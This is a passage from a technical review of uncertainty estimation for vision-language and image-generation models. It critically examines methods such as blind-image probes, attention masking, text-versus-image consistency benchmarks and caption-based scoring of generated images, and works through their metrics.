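| Number of meanings | 0.410 | 0.246 | 0.125–0.143 |
| **Slake, three checkers** | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008–0.247 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004–0.038 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.390 | 0.215 | 0.007–0.217 |
| Number of meanings | 0.426 | 0.201 | 0.007–0.132 |

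On Slake, the lowest figures all come from BiomedCLIP and the highest from Biomed-QwenVL, a medical vision-language model with two billion parameters. For three of the four baselines, Biomed-QwenVL gave worse calibration than rescaling without a checker. For word overlap, it gave worse calibration than no correction.

Padhi and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the main question of whether the checker separates right answers from wrong ones remains open. A low ECE doesn't show that it does, since even a constant score can have an ECE of zero.

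The fitted values suggest that something like this happened on Slake. With BiomedCLIP, *T* was 0.1 and *C* was 0.2 for all four baselines, so the formula raises the checker's confidence to the tenth power. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.001, and 0.7 becomes 0.028. Unless BiomedCLIP was often more confident than that, nearly every answer got a score of about 0.2, whatever the baseline. This would explain why four baselines with very different errors all ended up with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.008. LLaVA-Med got most Slake questions wrong, so a constant score of 0.2 could well have been close to its accuracy.

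The VQAv2 results are less extreme but raise a similar doubt. CLIP improved semantic entropy almost as much as the best checker did (ECE 0.038 against 0.029), although similarity models barely distinguished true sentences from false ones in the tests by Saito and colleagues. The fitted *T* for CLIP was 4.7. If CLIP's similarities were between 0.2 and 0.3, as its raw cosines typically are, the checker's factor would range only from 0.71 to 0.77. The formula would then do little more than multiply the original confidence by about three quarters and add 0.1. The version without a checker had no added constant, so it couldn't make the same adjustment. CLIP may have contributed something here, since short answers are easier to check than captions, but measuring how much would require a baseline with its own constant, or an AUROC.

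### Does the answer depend on the image?

Another approach is to test whether the vision-language model used the image at all, since a model can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's color without doing so. This test needs no separate grounding model.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a vision-language model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. They call the method BICR, for blind-image contrastive ranking. For each training question, they recorded the model's last-layer embedding just before it began to answer, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The probe turns each embedding into a confidence, $\hat{p}_{\text{real}}$ or $\hat{p}_{\text{blank}}$. Part of the training penalises wrong predictions in the usual way. For questions that the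 model answered correctly, there is an additional penalty:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (\hat{p}_{\text{real}} - \hat{p}_{\text{blank}})\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero only if the probe's confidence with the real image exceeds its confidence with a black image by at least the margin γ. If γ is 0.2, confidences of 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one give a penalty of 0.15. If the second confidence is 0.50 instead, the penalty is zero. The probe therefore learns to lower its confidence when the embedding looks like one from a black image. After training, it needs only the embedding from the real image, so the check adds almost no computation.

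The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 labelled questions from one dataset and tested it on seven datasets with five vision-language models. Its average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a similar probe trained only to predict correctness. ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.071. On another benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the black-image penalty improved the detection of unclear inputs by 0.02 to 0.04. The gains are modest, but the comparison between the probes is fair because both had the same kind of network and amount of tuning. On the medical and college-level questions, where the image should matter most, BICR improved calibration more clearly than ranking.

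BICR requires access to the model's internal state. It also produces its score before the model starts its answer, so it can't evaluate a particular answer. If the model could say either "cat" or "dog", the score is the same for both.

A model can ignore the image and still answer correctly. In a separate test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each image with a random one from the test set and checked whether the model's most likely first token changed. It stayed the same for 30% of questions with Gemma 3 and 63% with DeepSeek-VL2. For Qwen3-VL, accuracy was 73.5% on the questions where the token stayed the same and 65.9% on the others. Many questions in the first group probably had predictable answers.

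Some of the models may have used both images and reached the same answer. Nearly a third of the test questions ask whether a particular object is present. If the object is in neither image, a model that uses both correctly will answer "no" both times.

The most important cases are those where the model ignored the image, gave its first token a probability above 0.8 and was wrong. They made up 4% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. BICR's confidence in these answers averaged between 0.44 and 0.49 for four of the models and 0.71 for LLaVA-NeXT. Without the black-image penalty, the probe's confidence averaged between 0.53 and 0.67 for those four and 0.79 for LLaVA-NeXT. The penalty reduces false confidence, but a system that accepted answers with confidence above 0.5 would still accept many of these errors.

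### Hiding the part of the image that matters

A black image removes everything, including background that has nothing to do with the question. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, instead hide the regions that the model seems to rely on. They add up the attention that the words of the answer give to each patch of the image in the middle layers of the model, then remove the patches with the most attention. In some of their examples this was 60% of the image. With *H* for the average entropy of the model's token probabilities over the answer, they compute

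$$\mathrm{IS} = H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{full}}, \qquad s = H_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{IS}$$

IS is the image-information score, which is high if hiding the evidence makes the model less certain. The final uncertainty score *s* is low when the model is certain and that certainty depends on the image. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2 with the full image, and α = 1. If hiding the key region raises the first answer's entropy to 0.9, its score is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If it raises the second answer's entropy only to 0.25, that answer's score is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the second answer counts as more uncertain.

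Park and colleagues tested the parts separately on VILP, whose questions come with both ordinary pictures and pictures that contradict common knowledge. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Score | Ordinary pictures | Contradicting pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 |
| Image-information score alone | 0.609 | 0.752 |
| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.704 |

Entropy was useless when the picture contradicted what the model expected, and the image-information score corrected most of that failure. On those pictures, the image-information score did better alone than combined with entropy, so the best α depends on how often pictures are surprising, which a developer may not know in advance.

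Hiding the right region also helped. On VisualCoT, where people had marked the evidence for each answer, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.786 when the researchers hid the marked region and 0.778 when they hid the patches chosen by attention. It was 0.752 with the whole image blank and 0.733 with random patches hidden. The method needs only one answer and took 0.73 seconds per question on VILP, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy. It needs no training, but someone still has to choose α and the share of patches to hide. On CVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the AUROC was 0.732 with settings chosen on that dataset and 0.723 with settings chosen on another, so the settings seem to transfer reasonably well.

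The formula compares only how certain the model is with and without the visual evidence, so it can miss a change in the answer itself. Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.95 when the image shows a green banana, and gives "yellow" 0.95 when the banana is hidden. Hiding the banana changes the answer, but the entropy is about the same in both cases, so IS is close to zero. The method would then treat a correct, well-supported answer as if it did not depend on the image. Comparing the probability of the original answer with and without the evidence would detect the change.

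An answer can also depend on the image and still be wrong, as with the shadow mistaken for a dog. BICR and VAUQ are therefore better suited to detecting answers based on the model's expectations than answers based on a misreading of the image.

### Combining input ambiguity with answer diversity

Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, add information about the input to a score based on sampled answers. They start with the CLIP embeddings of the image and the question. A pair of Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a range of values instead of a single one, replaces each embedding with a distribution. The wider the two distributions are, the more ambiguous the method considers the input. This gives a first estimate of uncertainty, $m_0$. The researchers then sample 50 answers and compute a weighted volume much like UMPIRE's. They convert the volume into a second estimate, $\hat{u}$,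 and average the two:

$$m = w\,m_0 + (1 - w)\,\hat{u}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the estimate from the input and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the estimate from the answers. The two estimates count equally if their variances are equal, but the estimate from the answers gets most of the weight if it is much more precise.

Zhang and Carlone call the first estimate aleatoric and the second epistemic. But Gaussian processes also give wide distributions for inputs unlike their training data, which is usually a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The final score doesn't measure whether any answer matches the image, so fifty identical wrong answers about a clear picture could produce low values for both estimates.

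With LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE had an AUROC of 0.883 on VQAv2, 0.761 on OKVQA and 0.796 on AdVQA, a set of questions written to be hard for such models. UMPIRE scored 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the input. The formula for $\sigma_E^2$ depends only on the number of answers and the length of their embeddings. For 50 answers and this model's embeddings of 5,120 numbers, it gives about 0.000008. If the first estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1, *w* would be less than 0.1%, and the ambiguity of the image and question would hardly affect the result. The gain might instead come from other differences, such as how FUSE rescales the embeddings before measuring their volume.

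One of the paper's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The full score adds a multiple of the combined estimate's standard deviation to *m*. By the formula, that standard deviation is the same for every question, so leaving it out shouldn't change the ranking. Yet the reported AUROC fell by 0.003 or 0.004 on each dataset. The lead over UMPIRE is larger, but only 0.011 on OKVQA.

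## Do models answer alike when the same content comes as text or as an image?

Another way to test cross-modal consistency is to ask a model the same question as text and as an image of that text, then compare the answers. This test doesn't need a grounding model. Both forms have the same right answer, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a benchmark for running this test at scale. REST presents each question as text, as an image and as a mixture, such as an image of the question with the answer options as text. Most of the questions come from three existing sets: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). In every form, the prompts include an instruction to reason step by step, and the temperature is zero.

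A model that can't read the picture will answer differently, so REST also has each model transcribe it. The main results include only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. The model could still misread the picture when solving the problem, which is a separate run, but this is unlikely because the text is plain black on a white background.

Models may also have seen the published questions during training, probably as text, which would favour the text form. The researchers therefore generated a set of 150 new puzzles called SOEBENCH. Each puzzle gives equations such as 2A + B = 15, where the letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and asks for the value of a final expression.

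### Two rates, worked on five questions

The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in every form. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) considers only questions that the model answers correctly in at least one form, and gives the share of these that it gets wrong in another:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{\text{same answer in all forms}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CFR} = \frac{\text{right in some forms but not all}}{\text{right in at least one form}}$$

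Here are five invented questions.

| Question | Right answer | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | D | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | C | C |

The answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 match, so the RER is 3/5 = 0.6. The model gets questions 1 to 4 right in at least one form but gets 3 and 4 wrong in another, so the CFR is 2/4 = 0.5.

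The model gives the same wrong answer to question 5 in every form, which raises the RER but isn't counted in the CFR. If the model had answered C, A and D instead, the RER would fall to 0.4 and the CFR would stay the same. Neither rate alone measures how often a model repeats a mistake across forms, but the two can be combined to calculate it. The model is right in at least one form on 0.8 of the questions and right in every form on half of those, or 0.4 of all questions. Subtracting this from the RER of 0.6 leaves 0.2, the share of questions it answers identically but wrongly.

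### How consistent were fifteen models?

The RER, averaged over the four question sets, ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 84.7%. Even GPT-5-mini had a CFR of 8.7%. Including the questions that models misread lowered the RER by at most 1.6 percentage points, so reading errors explain little of the inconsistency.

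However, a low RER can reflect inability as well as inconsistency. Wrong answers to an open-ended problem rarely match by chance, whereas three random guesses among four options match one time in 16. Phi-3.5 solved about 1% of the equation puzzles, and its RER on them was zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an RER of 87.6% on ARC but only 13.3% on the puzzles, where it was right less than half the time.

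Most models did better with text. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini answered 84.4% of the questions correctly as text and 77.0% as images. On GSM-Symbolic, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% with text and 50.5% with images. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently work better with text, but the results on the new puzzles support this only weakly. Nine models scored higher with text and six with images, often by just one or two puzzles out of 150.

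Having models transcribe the image before solving the problem didn't reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic by 9.1 points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 points.

### Resolution and colour

REST+ tests whether the appearance of the text matters. It turns each of 1,085 MMLU questions into ten pictures, nine that combine three fonts with three resolutions and one with coloured text. GPT-5-mini's RER was 67.6%, compared with 85.8% on MMLU in REST. Some of this drop is automatic, because a model has more chances to disagree with itself across eleven forms of a question (the text and ten pictures) than across the three in REST. InternVL3-14B had the highest RER on REST+, at 72.1%.

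Lower resolution reduced consistency partly by making the pictures harder to read. This was the main problem for Claude Haiku 4.5, which transcribed 94.3% of the pictures perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4% at 50. On the pictures it read correctly, its RER was no lower at 50. GPT-5-mini's RER fell from 84.0% to 75.1% even on pictures it read correctly, so misreading does not fully explain its lower consistency.

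The evidence on colour is less convincing. Every model did better with at least one of six colours than with black text, and red and yellow often gave the best results. But each question appeared in only one of the six colours, so each colour covers a different set of about 180 questions, while the results for black cover them all. With so few questions per colour, chance alone would often put the best of the six above black. Red and yellow may also have been assigned to easier questions, which would raise every model's score on those colours.

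### Results for newer models

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on text and on pictures of text. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two of the newer models.

| Questions | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 92.3 | 90.9 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| ARC | 96.3 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 81.3 | 80.1 | 43.8 | 35.0 |
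| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 |

GPT-5.2 was almost as accurate with images as with text, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost two thirds of its accuracy on arithmetic. But similar accuracy doesn't imply similar answers. GPT-5.2 got about 19% of the GPQA questions wrong as text and 20% wrong as images. Its answers would have differed on about 39% of the questions if the two sets of errors didn't overlap, but may have differed on as little as 1% if it mostly missed the same questions.

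In *TokenSwap* (2026), Hua, Bishop and colleagues replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. All 42 models lost accuracy, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. For the strongest models, the loss came mainly from trouble recognising the pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with text, 97.6% when the words appeared as pictures of text, and 92.6% when they were replaced with pictures of the things they name.

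Some of this loss may be due to the pictures. Two people chose what each picture showed from four options and were right 92% and 89% of the time. The questions contained 4.6 pictures on average. A picture that doesn't convey the intended word changes the question, so a different answer isn't necessarily inconsistent.

### Why do the answers differ?

Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that models answer inconsistently when they represent text and images in different parts of their embedding space. To test this, they gave open models 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, along with each object's name as text and as an image of the written word. They averaged each input's embeddings and measured how often the text embedding closest to a photograph's, by cosine similarity, was its own label's. Models that matched more photographs to their labels tended to have a higher RER.

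This correlation is across models, so it may arise because better-trained models do well at both tasks. The matching score also measures separation only indirectly, because each photograph could be nearest to its own label even if all the photographs lay far from all the words.

Sun and colleagues propose a different cause, that models reason less when a question comes as an image. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer for text but only 32 for images. After they trained the model to produce its own text-mode reasoning when given images, its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. This is strong evidence for their explanation on that model and task, but shorter reasoning may explain less of the inconsistency in REST, where the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning in every form.

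Under both explanations, a model can read a picture correctly and still use its content differently from text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models could transcribe pictured evidence passages almost completely but used them differently from the same passages given as text.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, examined which individual questions produce disagreement in omni models, which process sound as well as images and text. They compared three models' answers to the same four-choice questions when the evidence was a recording and when it was an image, using 1,350 questions of one type and 465 of another. The two answers differed on 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and question type.

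The researchers trained a probe to predict disagreement from the model's internal states for both inputs. Most of the useful information lay in two directions of the embedding space. With only these directions, the probe's accuracy, averaged equally across agreements and disagreements, was between 0.64 and 0.72, where chance is 0.5. Subtracting the average difference between the sound and image states hardly affected the probe. A constant gap between the modalities therefore doesn't explain which questions produce disagreement, though it might help explain why some models are less consistent than others.

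Shifting the internal state along those two directions almost never changed the model's answer, so the signal that predicts disagreement doesn't seem to cause it. Shifting the state along the directions that encode the answer did change the answer, and doing so for only one modality made previously matching answers differ in 77% to 100% of cases. That is not very surprising, because the shift pushes one answer towards another option. Cho and Park acknowledge that the predictive signal may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is. Their probe also needs the internal states from both inputs, and when both inputs have been run it is easier to compare the two answers.

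### Does disagreement on one question predict an error?

A model's RER is an average, so it can't show which answers to doubt. A system could instead use disagreement between the answers to the text and image forms of each question as an uncertainty score, but no published study appears to have tested this.

The REST results allow a rough estimate of how often a model's text answer was right when its answers to all three forms agreed and when they didn't. The calculation used for the five invented questions gives the share of questions the model answered correctly in every form. The estimate combines that share with the model's accuracy on text. The table shows the estimates for MMLU. The AUROC uses a score of 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement.

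| Model | Text answer right when forms agree | Text answer right when forms differ | Share of text errors with disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92% | 41% | 59% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 59% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 67% | 52% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 65% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 93% | 43% | 99% | 0.58 |

Disagreement predicts errors, but for every model except Phi-4 it missed over 40% of the text errors, because the model gave the same wrong answer in all three forms. Phi-4's answers differed across the forms on 91% of the questions, so disagreement flagged nearly every answer, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same RER on MMLU (83.3% and 84.5%), but when their answers differed across the forms, Qwen's text answer was much more likely to be wrong than Claude's.

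Disagreement seems to be a better sign of error on the equation puzzles. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-32B never repeated a wrong answer in every form, so disagreement would catch every text error, with an AUROC of 0.90. But it would also flag many right answers, since the text answer was correct in 59% of the disagreements. On GSM-Symbolic, whose problems are also open-ended, about half of the model's text errors recurred in every form. These estimates come from rounded averages, and some of the apparent repetitions may be outputs that the researchers couldn't parse.

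A more serious limitation is that these figures don't compare disagreement between forms with disagreement among repeated samples from one form. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 when the question is text, and the reverse when it is an image. At temperature zero the two answers differ, but sampling ten answers to the text alone would probably reveal the same uncertainty. Disagreement between forms is most useful when the model confidently answers A to the text and B to the image.

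To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to sample several answers from each form. They could then split the entropy as for altered copies of an image. The part that comes from differences between forms is 0.02 in the first case and approaches ln 2 in the second. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) uses this calculation for biomedical images shown in different colours, which is a change within one modality. As a control, it draws the same number of answers from a single version of the image. A test of text against images would need the same control, because drawing more answers can improve an uncertainty score even when the form stays the same.

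The test would also need enough errors to compare the scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency with two other confidence signals on 50 questions per benchmark, and on the GPQA questions the differences were all within the margin of error. Since a repeated mistake looks the same as a repeated right answer, the test would have to report how many errors recur in every form. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) addresses this problem in training by rewarding agreement only when both answers are correct, but the correct answers aren't available to a deployed system.

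The researchers would also have to decide how to produce the second version of the content. REST renders text as an image, but a user who uploads a photograph of a bill has only the image. If the model transcribes the bill and misreads an 8 as a 3, it may give the same wrong total from the photograph and from its own transcription. A separate transcription program would make a shared mistake less likely. A photograph of a street is harder to convert to text, because the description may omit the detail needed to answer the question.

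## How is uncertainty measured when the output is an image, a sound or a video?

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until they have an image. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so one prompt with ten seeds gives ten images, much as sampling a language model ten times gives ten answers. But the model is trained to predict the noise in a noisy image, and turning those predictions into an exact probability for a finished image isn't feasible. Scores that need the probability of each output therefore can't be used directly.

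Other generators divide an image into tokens and predict them one at a time, as language models do. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names Janus-Pro, Emu3.5 and Infinity as examples. These models give each image a probability, but Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* that this probability is hard to relate to meaning. A change in brightness or contrast can alter it greatly while the content stays the same. Distances between images have a similar problem. If a zebra's black and white stripes swap places, nearly every pixel of the animal changes, but the picture still shows a zebra. A language-inference model can't group the images either, because it compares sentences.

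### Uncertainty about a prompt and about an image

Franchi and colleagues study how well a diffusion model can produce what a prompt describes, whereas most earlier research on these models tested whether an image resembled the training data. They call the uncertainty epistemic if the model hasn't learned what the prompt requires, as when a model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and objects, is given a prompt for the former Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida. They call it aleatoric if the prompt is ambiguous, as when "fis" is typed for "fish" and the model might produce a fish or a fist.

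Someone who already has an image may instead want to know whether that image is bad. The same prompt can produce a good image with one seed and a malformed one with another. A score for the prompt is the same for both images, just as semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question.

### Captioning the image

PUNC, a method by Franchi and colleagues, measures uncertainty by comparing texts. The generator makes one image from the prompt, a vision-language model captions it, and a standard similarity measure compares the caption with the prompt. This is a form of cross-modal consistency, but here the uncertainty is about the image rather than the text.

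Recall is the share of the prompt that reappears in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption that comes from the prompt. A model that doesn't know a concept will tend to leave it out, which lowers recall. A vague prompt leaves the model to add things of its own, which lowers precision. PUNC therefore uses low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. In the version called ROUGE-L, with prompt *c* and caption *ĉ*,

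$$\text{recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(c, \hat{c})}{|c|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(c, \hat{c})}{|\hat{c}|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and the bars mean the number of words.

Suppose the prompt is "a cat on a sofa" and the caption is "a black cat on a red sofa by a window". The caption contains all five words of the prompt in order, so recall is 1. It has ten words, so precision is 0.5. If the model draws a dog and the caption is "a dog on a sofa", recall and precision are both 0.8. The wrong animal lowers recall no more than a missing "a" would. It also lowers precision, so the two measures don't cleanly separate missing knowledge from a vague prompt. BERTScore, the alternative measure, compares words by their embeddings, so "couch" can count as a partial match for "sofa".

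Franchi and colleagues tested the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SDXS and PixArt-Σ. Newer ones such as Qwen-Image and FLUX 3 Klein have since appeared, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The ordinary prompts were 20,000 detailed GPT-4 descriptions of ImageNet photographs. The unfamiliar prompts described microscope images, satellite images and close-ups of textures, which the researchers expected to be rare in the training data.

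Three methods adapted as baselines measure uncertainty by comparing images with images. One generates two images with different seeds and measures how much they differ. Another adds noise to a generated image, removes the noise and measures the change. The third hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in. Each can measure differences pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the images.

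The AUROC here measures how well each method distinguishes unfamiliar prompts from ordinary ones. It doesn't measure how well the methods detect errors, because the test doesn't check whether the images were right. The table's scores are averages over the generators, but those for the noising and hiding methods exclude SDXS, which generates an image in a single step.

| Score | Microscopy | Satellite | Textures |
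|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.570 |
| PUNC, BERTScore recall | 0.893 | 0.736 | 0.570 |
| Noise added and removed, pixels | 0.663 | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| Parts hidden and refilled, LPIPS | 0.228 | 0.854 | 0.419 |
| Two images, pixels | 0.466 | 0.386 | 0.524 |
| Two images, LPIPS | 0.239 | 0.406 | 0.321 |

PUNC did very well on two of the three sets but only slightly better than chance on textures. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the generators may have seen textures in training after all. The texture result is also an average over four generators that differed widely. PixArt-Σ reached 0.841, while the other three scored between 0.456 and 0.507. PixArt-Σ accepts prompts of up to 300 tokens, while the others accept only 77. If a generator never receives the end of a long prompt, the caption will lack that content whether or not the model knows the concepts, which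 makes recall less informative.

### Does PUNC measure the image or the wording?

The result depends heavily on the captioning model. On microscopy prompts, ROUGE-L recall had an average AUROC of 0.908 with Molmo, 0.690 with LLaVA-NeXT and 0.470, which is below chance, with Llama 3.2 Vision. Since only the captioner changed, the score must partly reflect the captioner as well as the generator.

Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 wrote the ordinary prompts, while a LLaVA model wrote the unfamiliar ones. When LLaVA-NeXT writes the captions, it probably repeats some of the LLaVA model's stock phrases, which would raise recall on the unfamiliar prompts and make them look less uncertain. The unfamiliar prompts also open with a fixed sentence such as "This is a microscopic image", which an ordinary caption is unlikely to repeat. Some of them describe nothing that a picture could show. One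 satellite prompt includes the remark that the image lacks features "that would allow for a detailed analysis". Recall will be low for such a prompt however good the image is. The fixed opening can't explain everything, though, because the texture prompts open in the same way and were hard to detect.

Prompt length raises a more serious doubt about the results on vague prompts. ROUGE-L precision separated these single-line prompts, such as "An image of a goldfish", from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an average AUROC that rounds to 1.000. But precision can't exceed the length of the prompt divided by the length of the caption. With an 80-word caption, a five-word prompt can score at most 0.063, however well the image matches it, while a detailed prompt that shares only 20 words with the caption scores 0.25. Short prompts do leave more unspecified, but counting the words in the prompt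 might have worked just as well, without generating an image. A better test would use vague and specific prompts of the same length.

BERTScore precision, which doesn't have this strict limit, gave 0.990 on the vague prompts with LLaVA-NeXT but only 0.590 with Llama. The figures reported for Molmo match Llama's to every digit, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

Franchi and colleagues damaged ordinary prompts by adding spelling and grammar mistakes, then made a second version by also removing half the words. ROUGE-L precision had an AUROC of 0.341 on both versions, worse than chance. BERTScore did better, at 0.74. The ROUGE-L result is hard to explain if precision depends mainly on length, because the second version should then have been much easier to detect.

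It is also unclear whether the captioner receives the prompt. The formula for the captioning step includes both the prompt and the image, and a captioner that reads the prompt could repeat it and hide the generator's mistakes. The published captions suggest that this didn't happen. For a prompt about a tissue sample, Molmo described "colorful rocks or crystals", which would be unlikely if it had read the prompt. The formula may therefore be imprecise, but anyone who reimplements the method should not show the captioner the prompt.

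In another experiment, Franchi and colleagues did name the expected content. They generated images of heads of state and government and asked Molmo whether a given politician was in the picture. Molmo recognised Kishida in only 33% of real photographs from the web, but in 62% to 88% of the generated images, depending on which of the four generators made them. Its answers are therefore a poor guide to what the generators have learned about him.

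### Why did unfamiliar prompts give similar images?

Generating two images from the same prompt and comparing them is the closest equivalent to sampling several answers. On microscopy prompts, the unfamiliar prompt gave the more similar pair in about three quarters of comparisons (AUROC 0.239 with LPIPS). If the spread of outputs indicated missing knowledge, the unfamiliar prompt should have given the less similar pair.

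One possible reason is that a generator falls back on a standard pattern for unfamiliar subjects, such as a field of purple blobs for any kind of tissue, much as a language model can repeat the same wrong answer. Another is that microscope images and textures look similar throughout, so two of them look alike even when both are correct, while a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and against any background. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the unfamiliar prompts differ from the ordinary ones in both respects. In either case, a low spread between images is weak evidence that the generator can draw the subject correctly.

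### Disagreement among experts

Another way to look for missing knowledge is to hold the noise fixed and vary the model. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, do this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers exist in several versions called experts. Normally the model blends the experts' outputs. EMoE keeps them apart at the first such layer and passes each one separately through the rest of the network, with the same prompt and the same starting noise. After one denoising step, it measures how much the internal states differ:

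$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{Var}_i\,(m_{i,d})$$

Here $m_{i,d}$ is the *d*th number in the internal state of path *i*, and *D* is 81,920. The score is available before the model generates the image, so a system could refuse a risky prompt and skip most of the computation.

The main experiments used four experts, assembled from generators already shared online. The generators had not been trained to disagree in useful ways, and four versions of one generator may share the same gaps. But Berry and colleagues estimate that training an ensemble from scratch would take about 150,000 hours of GPU time for each member.

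They computed the score for 40,000 English captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, then generated the images. They graded the images by CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of the similarity between an image and its prompt. The average CLIP scores were 31.58, 31.55, 31.41 and 31.22, from the least to the most uncertain quarter of prompts. The averages fall as uncertainty rises, as expected, but by only 0.36 points in total, and the 0.03-point difference between the first two quarters is much smaller than the reported margin of 0.15.

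The uncertainty score separated languages better. Translating 10,000 of the captions into Finnish lowered the average CLIP score from 31.39 to 16.41, because the model often failed to draw what the prompt described. Uncertainty was generally higher for Finnish prompts, and it separated them from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU, an earlier ensemble-based method, and 0.543 for the entropy of the weights used to blend the experts. Finnish captions containing "pizza", which is the same word in both languages, were unusually likely to be in the lowest quarter of uncertainty, and their images often matched the captions better.

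The two results suggest that EMoE can detect prompts far from what the model learned. There is much less evidence that it can find the bad images among ordinary English prompts, which is probably what most users want.

### Varying the model's parameters

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) score the uncertainty of individual images in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*. Their method also holds the starting noise fixed, but it varies the parameters of one model instead of using several experts. It uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained values in the last layer as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution is wider for parameters that the training data determined less precisely. This approximation works with a model that has already been trained.

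The method draws five sets of parameters from the distribution and uses each to generate an image from the same noise. It then computes the CLIP embeddings of these images and measures their spread. If $v_d$ is the variance of the *d*th number in the embedding and σ is a small constant, the entropy is

$$u(z) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_d \ln\bigl(2\pi e\,(v_d + \sigma^2)\bigr)$$

where *z* is the starting noise. A low score means that small changes to the model leave the content of the image much the same. CLIP's text encoder plays no part in this score, which compares only images.

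The choice of embeddings strongly affects the score. When Jazbec and colleagues measured the spread in pixels instead, the score mainly picked out cluttered backgrounds. BayesDiff, an earlier method that works in pixels, had the same problem.

To test the score, they generated 12,000 images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They then compared these with real images using FID, a distance between the features of two sets of images, where lower is better. Here, precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images the generated set covers. These are the results for a model called UViT.

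| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Generative uncertainty gave the lowest FID of the four. The realism score, which measures how close an image is to real ones in a feature space, gave much higher precision, partly because precision also measures closeness to real images. Combining the two scores lowered the FID to 7.60, so they seem to detect partly different faults.

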